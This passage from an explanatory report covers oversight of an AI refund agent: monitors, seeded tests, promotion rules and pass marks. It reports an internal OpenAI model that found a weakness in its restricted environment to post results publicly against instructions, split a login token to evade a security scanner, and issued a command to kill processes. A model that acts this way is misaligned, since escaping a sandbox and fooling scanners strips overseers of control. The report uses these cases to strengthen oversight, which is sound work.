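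People should also check a random 20 of the agent's unflagged decisions each day, or 560 in total. If the monitor misses one deviation in ten, only about one unflagged decision in 940 is a deviation, so more than half of all samples of 560 would contain no deviations. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works, and the retailer still needs planted cases to estimate the monitor's miss rate.

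After that, the retailer can increase the agent's hours, volume and payment limit one at a time. If it changed all three in one week and errors went up, nobody could tell which change had caused it.

### Rules for widening authority

Jarmak examines a rule from a practitioner article by Priya C (2026), which suggests widening an agent's authority once people approve about 95% of its proposals without changes. The article gives no measurement to support this figure. For the refund agent at full volume, the remaining 5% would be 500 decisions a day that people used to correct or reject.

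The same percentage can also rest on different amounts of evidence. Nine unchanged approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 both give 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 98% for the first and between 83% and 95% for the second. Jarmak recommends first deciding how large an increase in failures would be unacceptable, then collecting enough cases to detect it. She also counts rejections and timeouts, tracks what happened after each approval, and keeps some irreversible actions under human approval permanently.

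In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose a more mechanical rule. An agent starts by observing, then produces drafts that people review, then proposes actions for approval, and finally acts alone under monitoring. To move up after the first drafts, it must need fewer corrections than it did three review periods earlier, and its correction rate must be below a set limit. If a validated quality score is available, enough of its outputs must pass that too. A person must then authorise the promotion, but the software demotes the agent automatically if its work deteriorates.

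| | Priya C's rule | Jarmak's method | Weber and Taneja's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | About 95% unchanged approvals | Approvals, changes and later outcomes for one action class | A falling and low correction rate for one skill |
| Sample size | None justified | Enough to detect a chosen rise in failures | A fixed number of outputs, left for the user to choose |
| Main weakness | Careless reviewers also approve without changes | Rare failures may need more cases than the company will ever have | A low correction rate may mean that reviewers stopped checking |

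Weber and Taneja's rule has another flaw if taken literally. An agent that needed no corrections three periods ago can't need fewer now, so a perfect record would prevent its promotion. The retailer could instead require a low correction rate that isn't rising.

There is no strong evidence that any of these rules leads to safe promotions. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each part, and an AI model scored the answers before people had validated them. The pilot measured the quality of the answers, which improved, but not whether promoted agents caused less harm. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that reviewers may become complacent and recommend periodic seeded checks, which would show whether a low correction rate comes from a better agent or a less careful reviewer.

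Understanding the agent also matters. Jarmak cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues (2025), in which people who understood an agent's behaviour poorly were less willing to give it more autonomy, even as it became more capable. Before approving a promotion, Danso could ask Brandt to predict which records the agent will change and show how she would reverse those changes.

Under a practical rule for the refund agent, the retailer would remove the gate for refunds of $200 to $250 on unopened goods only if the recheck of 300 past approvals described earlier was clean, Brandt had passed a recent seeded test, and Danso signed the promotion. Approval would become compulsory again if more than three of the latest 100 rechecked refunds were wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would exceed that limit in about 2% of samples, so chance alone would rarely demote it. Success with these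 refunds wouldn't count towards permission to make goodwill payments.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI restored limited access to an internal model that it had paused. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post some results only to the company's Slack, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment and then posted the results on the public site GitHub. In another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

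OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

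The sequence was sensible, but the published evidence for the decision is thin. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases or the catch rate, and it acknowledges that the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which did no harm because it timed out before running. The retailer should judge severity by what an action could have done, and replay each past incident many times. For example, it could send the sofa claim to a test copy of the agent 59 times with the goodwill function open.

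OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A small internal release is easier to monitor and withdraw than a public one, which reaches many more people and systems. This may explain why added monitoring was enough for one model and not the other, although their test results may also have differed.

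The retailer should apply the stricter standard to scope. If the agent uses a forbidden payment function in tests, a better monitor does not justify launching, because it will miss some attempts and the retailer may be unable to recover the money. Engineers should block the agent's access to the function and repeat the test.

### Pass marks for the refund agent

The retailer should write down its pass marks before anyone sees the results. The following marks are judgments about acceptable risk, and a company whose agent could cause more harm should set higher ones.

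| Test | Pass mark before launch | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, stops and alerts, including outage tests | Every test passes | The controls worked under the tested conditions |
| Agent's scope | No forbidden function used or refusal evaded in 300 varied cases | A rate below 1% in similar cases |
| Monitor | Flags at least 180 of 200 planted major deviations | A catch rate of roughly 85% to 93% or better |
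| Each supervisor, clear cases | Catches all 59, or 92 of 93 | A miss rate below 5% |
| Each supervisor, cases that need judgment | Catches at least 50 of 60 | A catch rate of roughly 72% to 91% or better |
| Each supervisor, false alarms | Passes up no more than 5% of other cases | At most five or six needless escalations a day across the team |

The pass mark for clear cases is high. An airport officer who caught 88% of planted threats would have almost no chance of catching 59 in a row. But a refund reviewer has an easier task, because the sum or date is visible on the screen and there are minutes rather than seconds to decide. The pass mark is lower for cases that need judgment because even careful people will miss some of them. If the retailer can't accept that miss rate for a kind of refund, it should require approval or have human staff handle those requests.

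The two tests for deviations take each supervisor about eight hours at four minutes a case, not counting the harmless cases mixed in. The tests should be spread over several days, since a rested reviewer's score wouldn't represent performance on a normal shift. Danso makes the launch decision, but he shouldn't be able to lower a pass mark on his own after seeing a result.

### Changes that require a retest

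A test result applies to one combination of agent, monitor, people and screen. Jarmak notes that the agent's record may no longer be a reliable guide after a change to the model, its instructions or the surrounding software. But the retailer doesn't have to repeat every test after every change.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Agent and monitor tests, shadow running, then a limited release |
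| New tool or payment function | Scope and gate tests, and planted misuse of the new function |
| New refund limit | Agent, monitor and supervisor tests with cases just inside and outside the limit |
| New supervisor or duty manager | The stop test and that person's seeded tests |
| New review screen or monitor setting | Seeded tests, comparing both d′ and c with earlier results |
| Queue more than 50% longer | Seeded tests at the new volume |
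| Major deviation with a new cause | Repeated replays of the incident and similar cases |

A new screen can change people's decisions even if their accuracy stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses d′ and c to study this effect, and reports that people's threshold for evidence stayed close to its level without AI when the AI assistance was organised around testing hypotheses. It also warns that accuracy alone can't reveal a shift in that threshold. If the retailer redesigned Brandt's screen to display a recommendation, it should check whether she had become more reluctant to report deviations that the software labelled minor.

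In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues leave open how often a company should test its overseers. The retailer could plant five cases a week for each reviewer, which takes about 20 minutes and gives each person 65 results a quarter. Danso can review the quarterly totals, but he should act sooner if a reviewer misses two clear cases in a month. Until that reviewer passes a new test, someone else should check the cases they settle as minor.
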